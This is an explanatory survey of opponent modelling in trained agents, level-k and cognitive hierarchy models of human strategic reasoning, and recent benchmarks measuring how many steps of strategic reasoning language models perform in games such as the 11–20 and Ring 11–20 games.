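# Probing whether trained agents internally model other agents' beliefs and strategies

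## What does it mean for a trained agent to model another agent?

An opponent model is an internal state of an agent that carries information about another agent's strategy, goals, abilities or beliefs. The term comes from work on competitive games such as chess, but researchers now use it for partners as well as rivals. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model as a function that takes part of an interaction's history as input and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next move or current plan. Programmers have written such functions by hand for decades. A neural network that learned to play by trial and error, without being explicitly trained to model other agents, may have formed an estimate of the other player, or it may play well without one.

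Whether an agent tracks its partner or follows a fixed routine matters to people who oversee the agent or work beside it. An agent that tracks its partner can adjust to an unfamiliar partner and also find that partner's weak points, while an agent with a fixed routine does neither. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that tools for interpreting trained networks could help automate the oversight of systems with many agents, which become harder to follow as the agents interact.

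### Policies and hidden states

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation and picks an action at each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The agent's policy is the resulting rule, which turns what the agent has observed into probabilities over actions. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, and each agent's reward can depend on what the others do. The agent under study is called the ego agent.

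A policy that sees only the current observation cannot learn about a partner over time. Many agents therefore use a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step, the network computes a new hidden state from the old one and the latest observation, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t), and the action depends on this new state. Anything the agent retains about its partner's past behaviour must be stored in that vector. In a language model, the record of past moves stays in the input text, and the model computes its hidden states from that text.

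### Good play without an opponent model

Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which the other player's choice matters. The ego agent and its opponent each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The ego agent wins 1 from the opponent if the coins match and loses 1 to it if they differ.

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given what a player expects the others to do. If the opponent will show heads, the ego agent's best response is heads. But the opponent's best response to heads is tails, the ego agent's best response to tails is tails, and the opponent's best response to that is heads again, so no pair of fixed choices is stable. A stable pair exists if the players can use mixed strategies, which choose actions at random with set probabilities. In that pair, both players show heads half the time. This pair is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies,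 one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest.

Suppose the ego agent shows heads with probability q and the opponent with probability p. The ego agent's expected payoff is (2q − 1)(2p − 1). At q = 1/2 the first factor is zero, so the expected payoff is zero whatever the opponent does. No opponent can exploit this agent, even though it needs no memory or information about its opponents and could choose its moves by flipping a fair coin. Its ability to break even on average against experts therefore doesn't show whether it models them.

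An agent can play even a complex game well without modelling its particular opponents. Brown and Sandholm (2019) built Pluribus, a program that beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker. They point out that in a two-player zero-sum game whose rules favour neither side, a Nash equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average. The earlier superhuman programs for checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all tried to approximate such an equilibrium rather than exploit their opponents' weaknesses. An equilibrium strategy no longer has that guarantee with six players, but Pluribus still plays a fixed strategy that ignores the tendencies its opponents reveal. When it searches ahead, it assumes that each opponent, whoever it is, may continue with any of four strategies: a precomputed one, or versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising.

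Playing like this protects the ego agent if its opponent changes strategy. An ego agent that always shows heads because its opponent has favoured heads so far wins only until the opponent switches to tails, and then loses 1 every round. Albrecht and Stone describe methods with an adjustable setting for this risk, ranging from relying completely on the agent's model to falling back on a safe strategy.

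A theoretical result points the other way. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that goal-directed agents must acquire world models, which predict how their environment evolves, to reach a certain degree of flexibility. If the other players count as part of the environment, a sufficiently flexible agent would have to carry predictive information about them too. Matching pennies sets a single goal, so the theorem barely applies to it. A sequel, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), notes that randomised policies commonly avoid a deeper understanding of the task. Playing matching pennies by flipping a fair coin fits that description.

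### When a model pays

The half-and-half mix breaks even on average against any opponent. If the opponent is biased, a player could win more by exploiting the bias, and we can calculate the missed gain.

Let z stand for the opponent's type, meaning whatever is fixed about the opponent and unknown to the ego agent. Let u(a, z) be the expected payoff of action a against type z. The value of knowing the type is

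E_z[max_a u(a, z)] − max_a E_z[u(a, z)]

where E_z is the average over types. In the first term the ego agent learns the type and then picks the best action for it. In the second it has to pick one action for all types at once. The difference is never negative, and it is zero whenever a single action is best against everybody. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, for instance, defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so a perfect model of the other player earns nothing.

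Suppose an ego agent plays matching pennies against an opponent that shows heads with probability 0.8 or with probability 0.2, each type equally likely. If the agent knows it faces the 0.8 type, it shows heads, wins 80% of rounds and loses 20%, and so earns 0.6 a round. If it knows it faces the 0.2 type, it shows tails and earns the same. If it doesn't know the type, it faces heads half the time on average and earns an average of 0 whatever it shows, so knowing the type is worth 0.6 a round.

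The agent isn't told the opponent's type, but it can infer the type from the opponent's past coins. After one observed coin, the best policy is to copy it, which matches the opponent's next coin with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and earns 0.36 a round. After three observed coins, showing whichever side came up more often earns about 0.48, and this approaches 0.6 with more coins. So the simple rule "show what the opponent showed last" earns more than half of what a perfect model could. Profitable adaptation is better evidence of an opponent model than unbeatable play is, but a very simple rule can still produce it.

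The formula also doesn't specify what z should contain, which depends on the game. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent's next action is what matters, with chess, where strong play also requires reasoning about board positions further ahead. An agent might accurately estimate something other than what its game requires, or something a researcher did not think to look for.

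### Four claims about what is inside

"The agent models its opponent" can mean at least four things, each of which takes more to establish than the one before:

1. Information about the other agent is present in the network.
2. The network computed that information.
3. The information drives the agent's actions.
4. The information includes the other agent's own beliefs about the ego agent.

The biased-coin opponent supplies examples of the first three. The fourth needs an opponent who forms expectations about the ego agent.

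Information about an opponent's type can be present in a network's hidden state without the network having computed it. Suppose the hidden state holds the opponent's last coin only because that coin was part of the latest observation. The coin matches the opponent's bias 80% of the time. A probe, which is a small predictor trained to read a chosen variable from a network's hidden states, could therefore use the coin to identify the opponent's type with 80% accuracy.

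As an example of computation, suppose instead that the hidden state holds d, the number of heads so far minus the number of tails. No single observation contains d, so the network must have accumulated it. A perfect reasoner would need only d to infer the opponent's type, because by Bayes' rule the odds that the opponent is the heads-loving type are 4^d to 1. After five coins, the sign of d identifies the type 94% of the time.

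A network could keep this count accurately and still choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. To show that the count affects the agent's moves, a researcher has to intervene on it, for example by changing d from +3 to −3 in the hidden state, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the agent switches from heads to tails.

Language models can predict an opponent's moves accurately and still respond poorly. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted the opponent's move with 96.8% accuracy, yet earned about as much as random play would, 0.97 a round less than the best response. The predictions and the moves came from separate prompts, so the model may not have formed the prediction while choosing its move.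 That can't fully explain the shortfall, because another model, Mixtral, still fell 0.64 a round short when it was given its own prediction before each move. A later model trained to reason, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, predicted only 64% of moves correctly but fell just 0.07 a round short.

In newer models and richer settings, reporting what a partner knows and acting on it still look like separate skills, and neither is a safe proxy for the other. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) placed seven frontier models in simulated households where each agent sees different things and can send only limited messages. On the hard tasks, the models correctly answered 45% of questions about who knew what, but no model succeeded in all three attempts at any task. That failure is partly due to selection, since the generator built those tasks largely from examples that current models had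 failed. On the standard tasks, two Gemini models completed the task more often (39% and 43% of attempts) than they answered the questions correctly (about 28% each).

Beliefs about beliefs matter once the opponent is also watching the ego agent. Suppose the ego agent has shown heads four times in a row. The opponent, who wins when the coins differ, now expects heads and plans to show tails. An ego agent that represents this expectation has a second-order belief, a belief about what another agent believes, and can use it to show tails and win. The household tasks of Juneja and colleagues use the same kind of nesting: one agent puts a bowl on a table, a second must know that it is there, and a third must know that the second knows. Level-k estimation, a method from behavioural economics, uses people's choices to estimate how many such steps of reasoning they take.

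This is the hardest of the four claims to establish, because a simpler explanation is nearly always available. An agent could have learned that tails tends to follow its own runs of heads, and it would make the same winning move without representing anything the opponent expects.

### Explicit and emergent models

Some agents have an opponent model because their designers put one in. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built an agent whose network takes as input the state of the game, the agent's own goal, and an estimate of the other player's goal. To produce the estimate, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position and searches for the goal that would have made the other player's last move most likely. It refines the estimate with ten small optimisation steps every turn.

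One test was a coin-collecting game for two agents. Each agent had a secret colour, and the pair earned more for coins in either agent's colour and lost reward for coins in a third. Agents with no model of their partner collected as many harmful coins as coins in their partner's colour. Agents that received the partner's true colour as an input collected their own and their partner's coins equally. The agent that inferred the colour performed between these two. Two other designs learned to predict the partner's next action correctly about half the time but could not distinguish the partner's coins from the harmful ones. Across three games, the inferring agent settled on the right goal in roughly 60 to 80% of episodes.

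In a design like this, the first three claims fairly clearly hold. The estimate has its own place in the network, the agent calculates it from observed moves, and it feeds straight into the policy. (The agent that received the true colour shows that a network can use information it never computed.) The fourth claim fails because simulating the partner requires the partner's estimate of the ego agent's goal, and the method instead supplies the ego agent's real goal, as though the partner already knew it.

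Alternatively, a model may emerge from reward alone. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained a plain recurrent network to make soup in a cooperative kitchen game with partners who worked at different speeds. The network had no module for modelling others, and its only training signal was reward for the task. The researchers could still read the partners' speeds from its hidden state, but much less accurately when the network could not influence which job its partner did. This fits the formula above, because an agent that cannot reassign its partner has less to gain from knowing what the partner is good at.

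Albrecht and Stone note that explicit models are easier to inspect, while implicit ones may combine modelling and planning more naturally. When a model emerges during training, the agent's design does not show where the estimate is stored or whether there is one. Each of the four claims needs its own evidence. Mon-Williams and colleagues tested for representations of partners' abilities and left open whether networks this simple can also learn how their partners perceive them.

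## How is depth of reasoning estimated from human choices?

Economists who study how people reason about one another can usually observe only people's choices, so they estimate depth of reasoning from them. They assume that a person reasons in steps, calculate what someone would choose after each number of steps, and find the number that best matches the person's choices. Most of these experiments use simple games that people play once, or without learning the results, because feedback would let them copy whatever worked before.

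### The guessing game

In the guessing game, each player in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, because at any higher shared number each player would do better by going a little lower. First-time players rarely reach this equilibrium. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) reports that the group average is typically between 20 and 35.

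The level-k model explains these averages by assuming that people stop reasoning after a few steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and picks at random, which gives 50 on average. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects guesses of 33.3 and answers 22.2, and a level-3 player answers 14.8. Level k guesses 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches the equilibrium of 0 only as k grows without limit. (This ignores the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.)

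For any game, the model takes a level-0 strategy s_0 as given and defines the higher levels one after another:

s_k = a best response to s_{k−1}, for k ≥ 1

The number k is the player's depth of reasoning. Every player above level 0 believes that all the others reason exactly one step less.

Camerer and colleagues proposed a more plausible belief. In their cognitive hierarchy model, a level-k player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of the population at each level follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

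f(k) = e^{−τ} τ^k / k!

Under this distribution f(k)/f(k−1) equals τ/k, so each further step is relatively rarer than the one before. Camerer and colleagues justify the pattern by the growing load on working memory. A level-k player knows the true proportions of the levels below k but overlooks everyone at level k or above, and so believes that the share at level h is

g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + … + f(k−1)], for h < k

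If τ = 1.5, about 22% of people are at level 0 and 33% at level 1. A level-2 player considers only these two groups, and rescaling their shares to add up to 1 gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6. This player expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and so guesses two thirds of that, 26.7.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, each further step of reasoning changes the guess less. A level-3 player guesses 23.9 and a level-4 player 22.8, and the guesses settle near 22 because players at high levels have a nearly correct picture of the population. A guess of 22 therefore indicates a very deep thinker in this model, but a level-2 player in the level-k model.

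### What people choose

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) reports the classic experiment. Groups of 15 to 18 people played four rounds in a classroom for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) a round. Some groups aimed for two thirds of the average, others for half of it or four thirds of it. First-round guesses averaged 36.7 when the target was two thirds and 27.1 when it was half, and nobody chose 0 in either case. Almost half of these guesses were close to the numbers reached by one or two steps of reasoning from 50, and few fell between those numbers. At most 10% of people went three or more steps.

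Guesses fell towards 0 over the four rounds of these games, but the most common depth of reasoning stayed at two steps when Nagel measured it from the previous round's average, which players had seen, instead of from 50. A simple adjustment rule fitted the changes in guesses better than deeper reasoning did. Players who had guessed too high usually undercut the previous average by a larger proportion in the next round, and players who had guessed too low usually undercut it by a smaller one. About 73% of changes among players who had not won followed this rule. People can thus move towards an equilibrium by learning, without reasoning any further about each other.

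Matrix games, in which a table lists the payoffs for every pair of actions, give similar results for first choices. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) summarises a 1994 experiment by Stahl and Wilson with ten games of three actions each. Roughly 25% of players fitted level 1, 50% fitted level 2 and 25% played the equilibrium. In *On Players Models of Other Players*, Stahl and Wilson (1995) tested a richer theory with five types of player who differ in how they model the others. The "worldly" type expects to meet a mixture of the other four. The experiment supported this theory, but they rejected a further type that has fully accurate expectations about everybody, including others of the same type.

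The guessing game is an imperfect measure of reasoning depth because players may spot the equilibrium or rule out absurd numbers instead of reasoning from 50. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game with fewer distractions. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. A player who ignores the other would obviously request 20. A level-1 player requests 19, a level-2 player 18 and a level-3 player 17.

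They gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory:

| Request | Level | Share of students | Share in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6% | 5% |
| 19 | 1 | 12% | 10% |
| 18 | 2 | 30% | 15% |
| 17 | 3 | 32% | 20% |
| 16 | 4 | 6% | 25% |
| 15 | 5 | 1% | 25% |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 13% | 0% |

When Arad and Rubinstein asked students afterwards to explain their choices, almost all of those who had asked for 17, 18 or 19 described level-k reasoning, though the figure for 17 alone was 77%. Only one student described a fourth step, and most of those who had asked for 16 or less were guessing. These explanations matter because we can't tell from a request alone whether a student took four steps of reasoning or guessed.

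### Fitting levels to noisy choices

Since some people guess and others make mistakes, analysts usually estimate levels for the whole population at once. They treat it as a mixture of levels in unknown proportions. Let π_k be the share of people at level k, and let P_k(a) be the probability that a level-k player chooses action a. If a person chooses a_g in game g, the probability of everything that person chose is

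Σ_k π_k ∏_g P_k(a_g)

Multiplying this over all the people gives the likelihood of the data. Maximum-likelihood estimation finds the shares and the amount of noise that maximize it.

Noise enters through P_k. In the simplest version, players choose their level's action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise pick any action at random. Another common version is the noisy best response, which makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones:

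P_k(a) = exp(λ u_k(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ u_k(b))

Here u_k(a) is the payoff a level-k player expects from action a. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches an exact best response.

Arad and Rubinstein applied the simple version to the 11–20 game, with levels 0 to 3 in the mixture. They estimated shares of 5%, 13%, 39% and 43%, and an error rate of 32%. We can roughly reconstruct the error rate by hand. Players at these four levels never request 11 to 16, but a random choice is one of those six numbers 60% of the time. About 20% of the students requested them, so about a third of all requests must have been random.

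The model then predicts that 30% of students request 18 (0.68 × 0.39 + 0.32 × 0.1), which matches the data. By Bayes' rule, a student who requests 18 has about a 0.89 probability of being a level-2 player. But a student who requests 20 is almost as likely to be choosing at random as to be a level-0 player. Adding levels 4 and 5 to the mixture did not significantly improve the fit.

The noisy best response can distort the estimated share of players at each level. A level-1 player expects the others to choose at random, so in many games no single mistake lowers this player's expected payoff much, and the formula predicts widely spread choices. Higher-level players expect a specific action, so mistakes lower their expected payoff more and their predicted choices are more concentrated. Scattered choices therefore tend to be labelled level 1. Georganas and colleagues point out that even randomly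 generated data will typically make level 1 look like the most common type, and suggest that this could explain why so many studies find that level 1 is the most common.

### Where the reasoning starts

The level assigned to a choice also depends on the assumed level 0. In the version of the guessing game where the target is half the average, a guess of 25 is one best-response step from 50. A player could also reach 25 through two rounds of eliminating bad guesses, starting from 100. The first round rules out guesses above 50, because half the average can never exceed 50. The second rules out guesses above 25, because the target can't exceed 25 if everyone guesses 50 or less.

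Nagel could test whether players reasoned from 100 or from 50 because she had varied the target. With a target of four thirds of the average, every step from 100 leads back to 100, while one step from 50 leads to 66.7. The median first guess was 66, which fits one step from 50.

Experimenters don't always have such a check. Arad and Rubinstein describe a dispute over hide-and-seek games, in which one player picks a hiding place and the other tries to find it. Crawford and Iriberri assumed a particular starting point (level 0) for players' reasoning and estimated that many players were at levels 3 and 4. Penczynski later analysed the arguments players gave for their choices, and found that the players had no common starting point and that few took more than two steps from their own.

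Different levels may also choose the same action. In a two-player guessing game, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best answer for everyone from level 1 upwards and a guess of 0 reveals very little about a player's level. Even the 11–20 game has this problem under the cognitive hierarchy model. Arad and Rubinstein estimated τ = 2.36 when they fitted this model, and at that value every level from 3 upwards requests 17.

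Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, measured depth of reasoning under weaker assumptions. Her experiment uses ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on their own action and the action of the next player round the ring. In a ring of four, the fourth player has one action that is best whatever anyone else does. A second version of the game changes only the fourth player's payoffs, so that a different action becomes best.

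The third player has a reason to respond to this change only if they expect the fourth player to act rationally. The second player has a reason to respond only if they also believe that the third player expects this, and the first player needs one more step. The key assumption is that people who don't reason far enough round the ring make the same choice in both versions. Each person plays in all four positions, so an experimenter can see where that person stops responding.

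Kneeland classified 93% of her subjects as rational. She found that 71% also believed that others were rational, 44% held second-order beliefs that others were rational, and 22% went at least one order further. But Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020) warn in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* that the game itself can still influence the result, so they developed a modified ring game.

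A person can also arrive at a high-level choice without holding nested beliefs. Arad and Rubinstein note that a level-3 player can count down from 20 to 17, remembering only the latest number, without thinking "the other player thinks that I think that they will ask for 20". Most people struggle with sentences that nest four or five thoughts, but counting down requires no nesting. A high k is therefore weaker evidence of second-order beliefs than it may seem. Some researchers have looked for further evidence by recording which payoffs people look up before they choose, or by scanning their brains.

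### Limited ability or a low opinion of others

A person who stops at level 2 may be unable to go further, or may expect the others to stop at level 1. Georganas and colleagues describe each player by a capacity, the most steps the player could take in a given game, and a level, the number the player actually takes, which may be lower. A player who could take four steps but expects level-1 opponents makes the same choice as a player who can take only two.

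It is often smart to stop reasoning early. In Nagel's two-thirds sessions, the best first guess, given what the others guessed, was about 25, which is close to level 2. A player who had worked out the equilibrium and guessed 0 would have lost to someone who reasoned less or judged the group more realistically.

A variant of the 11–20 game gives good evidence that players' expectations matter. Arad and Rubinstein added a rule that a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. This makes 20 more attractive but leaves the action of every level unchanged. They assigned the versions at random, so the two groups of students should have had similar abilities. With the new rule, 10% of students asked for 17, down from 32%, and 47% asked for 19, up from 12%, presumably because many expected the other player to ask for 20.

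Georganas and colleagues manipulated expectations more directly. Their 116 students first took quizzes, including IQ questions and a memory test. They then chose an action against each of three opponents: a random one, the person with the highest total score and the person with the lowest. In one family of games, the students played at higher levels against the top scorer than against the bottom scorer. In a second family, two-person guessing games, they did not.

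People may also choose their depth by weighing the benefit of another round of reasoning against the mental effort it takes. If so, higher stakes should lead to deeper reasoning. Camerer and colleagues found that raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per person per round roughly doubled the estimated τ in a version of the guessing game whose equilibrium is 72. Only 14 people played for the higher stakes, so the evidence is fairly thin, but it fits another pattern in their data. The estimated τ was 3.7 among game theorists and 3.0 among students at Caltech, a highly selective science university, compared with 1.0 among chief executives. People with training or unusual analytical skill probably find each step less tiring, although they may also have expected deeper reasoning from the other players.

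### Predicting new choices

Despite these ambiguities, the models predict group behaviour fairly well. Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 guessing-game data sets and found a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. In 60 games of other kinds, the median was 1.55 and half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. They recommend 1.5 as a default for a new game.

To test such forecasts, they split the other games into five data sets, estimated τ from four and predicted choices in the remaining one, doing this for each set in turn. In four of the sets, the model's mean squared error was between about a sixth and a little over half that of Nash equilibrium. In the fifth, a game about entering a market, equilibrium already predicted choices closely, and the two models did about equally well.

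A player who best-responded to the cognitive hierarchy model's forecasts would have earned more than the subjects actually did, capturing between 17% and 71% of the gain available from knowing exactly how often the others chose each action. A player who best-responded to the equilibrium forecasts would have captured at most 39% of that gain, and in one data set would have lost money. A crude model of other people with a single parameter to estimate is therefore useful even if nobody reasons exactly as it describes.

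The model also clearly fails in some games. In three of Stahl and Wilson's matrix games, many people chose an equilibrium action that no number of reasoning steps leads to, and Camerer and colleagues left these games out when they estimated a common τ for that data set. But the survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2013) concludes that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does.

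### Does a person keep the same level?

A model can forecast a group's choices even if it describes individual members poorly. If level 2 describes something lasting about a person, that person should also tend to play at level 2 in other games. In an early test, Stahl and Wilson estimated each person's type from nine games, checked it against three more, and counted 35 of 48 people as stable. This was a lenient test, since people counted as stable if their original type had at least a 15% probability given the new choices.

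Georganas and colleagues ran a stricter test by estimating levels separately in each game. They used two families of games: four "undercutting" games, in which a player mostly wins by choosing exactly one less than the opponent, much as in the 11–20 game, and six two-person guessing games. They measured how often a person's level in one game matched their level in another, and compared this with the rate expected if everyone drew a new level at random for each game.

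| Games compared | Same level | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| One family against the other | 27.3% | 29.4% |

Levels were fairly stable within the undercutting games, barely more stable than chance within the guessing games, and unrelated between the two families. If one person had a higher level than another in the undercutting games, their order was slightly more likely to reverse than to hold in the guessing games. The quizzes generally didn't predict levels, except that people at levels 0 and 1 in the undercutting games tended to do worse on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

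Georganas and colleagues suggest that level-k reasoning is one of several rules of thumb, and that only some games prompt people to use it. The instructions may matter as much as the game. In Georganas and colleagues' guessing games, only 14% of choices exactly matched the prediction for level 1, 2, 3 or equilibrium, compared with 49% in an earlier experiment by Costa-Gomes and Crawford with games of the same kind. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had admitted only people who passed a test on working out their own and their opponent's best responses, so they may have taught their subjects the reasoning they then measured.

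## How many steps of strategic reasoning do language models show in their play?

Language models tend to play classic games as if they took one or two more steps of reasoning than people do, and some can carry out ten steps when the prompt specifies the number. Researchers get these figures with the methods economists use on people, and, as with people, different ways of thinking can lead to the same choice. Language models are also harder to assess because their training text discusses the classic games and their solutions at length.

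### Levels fitted to free play

In the simplest studies, a model plays a game designed for people, and the researcher estimates from its choices how many steps of reasoning it used. Kader and Lee did this in 2024 with the two-person guessing games of Costa-Gomes and Crawford. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) reports their results as about three steps for models trained to reason before answering and fewer than two for people. In 2025, Alekseenko and colleagues tested models on the game where the target is two thirds of the average guess. Models guessed about 18 and people about 37, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026).

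A guess of 18 is about two and a half steps of reasoning from 50, but it would be too low against human players, since the best first guess in Nagel's sessions was about 25.

A model's limit on steps of strategic reasoning need not match a person's. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) attributes people's low levels of reasoning to limits such as working memory and time pressure, and a reasoning model's to its computing budget, the length of text it can handle and its training data.

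Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) evaluated 22 models in *LLM Strategic Reasoning* and argued that tests based only on the Nash equilibrium overlook depth of reasoning. *CHBench* (2025), a benchmark that fits level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to language models' choices, stops at level 4 because higher levels barely improve the fit. But the predicted choices for levels 3 and 4 were nearly identical, so the benchmark could hardly have detected deeper reasoning.

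Repeated games can show whether a model adjusts to its opponents. Teo had open-weight Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters play ten rounds of a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round, and every token a player puts into a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so contributing helps the group but costs the contributor. People start by giving about half their tokens and then give less. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and continued even when the prompt announced the last round. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed level for a type of game and don't revise it as they play.

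A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5, adjusted its level of reasoning to its opponent's in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had people and language models play rock-paper-scissors against programs at levels 0, 1 and 2, for 40 rounds each. For the language models, they renamed the moves J, Q and Z. People did slightly worse as the program's level rose, and a DeepSeek model did much worse. GPT-5 outscored people at every level. When the researchers fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to the choices, GPT-5 most often came out exactly one level above its opponent, whichever opponent it faced. People reliably did this only against level 0.

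The comparison favours GPT-5 somewhat, because its prompt listed the last ten rounds while people had to remember them. The fitted levels also describe play only approximately. In a second game, where an employee decides whether to work and an employer decides whether to inspect, the best-fitting account of GPT-5's play included second-order beliefs. Simulated players built from that account switched choices in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 switched in 53%.

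### When two levels make the same choice

Zhang and Sarkar give a formal condition for inferring a player's level of reasoning from its choice. A game distinguishes levels up to depth K when the actions s_0, s_1, …, s_K are all different, where s_k is the action of a level-k player.

Zhang and Sarkar show how a negotiation game used in earlier work fails to distinguish levels of reasoning. Two players each claim items from a shared pool and get what they claimed only if the pool can cover both claims. Suppose the pool holds three books and two hats, and a level-0 player claims two books and one hat. A level-1 player who values every item claims the rest, one book and one hat. A level-2 player then claims what that leaves, which is again two books and one hat, so an observer can't tell from the claim whether a player reasoned for two steps or not at all.

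If a game has finitely many actions, the sequence of choices at successive levels of reasoning must eventually repeat, so the game can measure only up to some maximum depth. Zhang and Sarkar designed the Ring 11–20 game to reach depth 9. It combines Arad and Rubinstein's money request game with Kneeland's ring. Five players sit in a circle and each picks a number from 1 to 20. A player earns that number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than the left neighbour's number, plus 3 if it is exactly 7 more than the right neighbour's. A level-k player expects both neighbours to be at level k−1.

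A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. If both neighbours pick 20, the best choice is 17, which earns 17 + 10 = 27. If both pick 17, the best choice is 14, which earns 24. If both pick 14, the best choice is 11, which earns 21.

Against 11, undercutting again would mean picking 8 and earning only 18. Picking 20 earns 20 without any bonus, but picking 18 earns the smaller bonus and a total of 21. So level 4 jumps up to 18. Continuing in the same way gives

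20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13

for levels 0 to 9. Against 13 the best choice is 20, worth 23 with the smaller bonus, so level 10 coincides with level 0.

The jumps catch a shortcut. A model that noticed the first few numbers falling by 3 and kept subtracting would pick 8 at level 4, which matches no level at all. Zhang and Sarkar's other three games don't have this protection, since their sequences move by equal steps almost throughout:

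- In a modified 11–20 game, players request 50 to 70 and get a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for exactly 1 less. The sequence runs 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50.
- In an all-pay auction, both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins 12. The sequence runs from 0 up to 10.
- In a Nash demand game, two players each demand part of a prize of 20. If the demands fit, both players get what they asked for. If not, the lower demand earns 80% of its value and the other earns nothing. The sequence runs from 20 down to 11 and then skips to 9.

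### Carrying out a depth set by the prompt

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In the first condition, the prompt described the opponent's level, from 0 to 9, and the correct answer was the action one level higher. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model chose exactly the right action and, in brackets, the percentage in which its choice was within one level of it.

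| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 (99.0) | 54.0 (100.0) | 49.0 (91.0) | 41.1 (97.8) |
| Qwen 3.6 | 91.0 (95.5) | 92.5 (100.0) | 83.5 (94.0) | 86.0 (98.3) |
| Gemma 4 | 88.5 (96.5) | 87.5 (95.5) | 88.0 (89.5) | 71.1 (80.6) |
| DeepSeek v4 | 89.5 (99.5) | 91.0 (100.0) | 86.5 (89.0) | 86.7 (89.4) |

Three of the models were usually right, though Gemma tended to fail at depths 9 and 10. The ring scores are the most informative, because a model can't get them by extending a simple pattern.

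Sonnet 4.6 played one level short of the target at depths beyond 4. Against a level-5 opponent in the modified 11–20 game, for example, the right request is 58, and a player one level short requests 60. Zhang and Sarkar checked the chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, and found that Sonnet calculated the best responses correctly but took the wrong number of steps. The experiment can't separate a limit on depth from an effect of the prompt's wording, because the errors began where the wording changed. For opponents up to level 3 the prompt described the opponent's thinking in nested sentences, and from level 4 it named the level and defined it.

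In this condition, the prompt specifies how many steps of reasoning the model should use. The scores therefore measure what Georganas and colleagues call capacity, the most steps a player could take, rather than how many the model would take without that instruction.

### Inferring the level from past play

In the second condition, the prompt omitted the description and the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices against other players. Zhang and Sarkar generated these choices with a noisy best response at three noise levels. The models did worse with more noise. With the least noise they scored as follows:

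| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 81.0 (81.0) | 14.0 (86.0) | 2.0 (6.0) | 61.1 (61.1) |
| Qwen 3.6 | 90.5 (90.5) | 10.0 (80.0) | 1.0 (1.0) | 64.4 (64.4) |
| Gemma 4 | 90.0 (90.0) | 14.0 (77.5) | 2.5 (4.0) | 65.6 (71.1) |
| DeepSeek v4 | 80.5 (90.5) | 18.0 (89.5) | 0.5 (0.5) | 55.0 (56.1) |

The high scores in the first column don't require deep reasoning. For any opponent above level 0, a model can get the right answer by finding the most common number in the history and taking one best-response step from it. It doesn't need to infer why the opponent chose that number.

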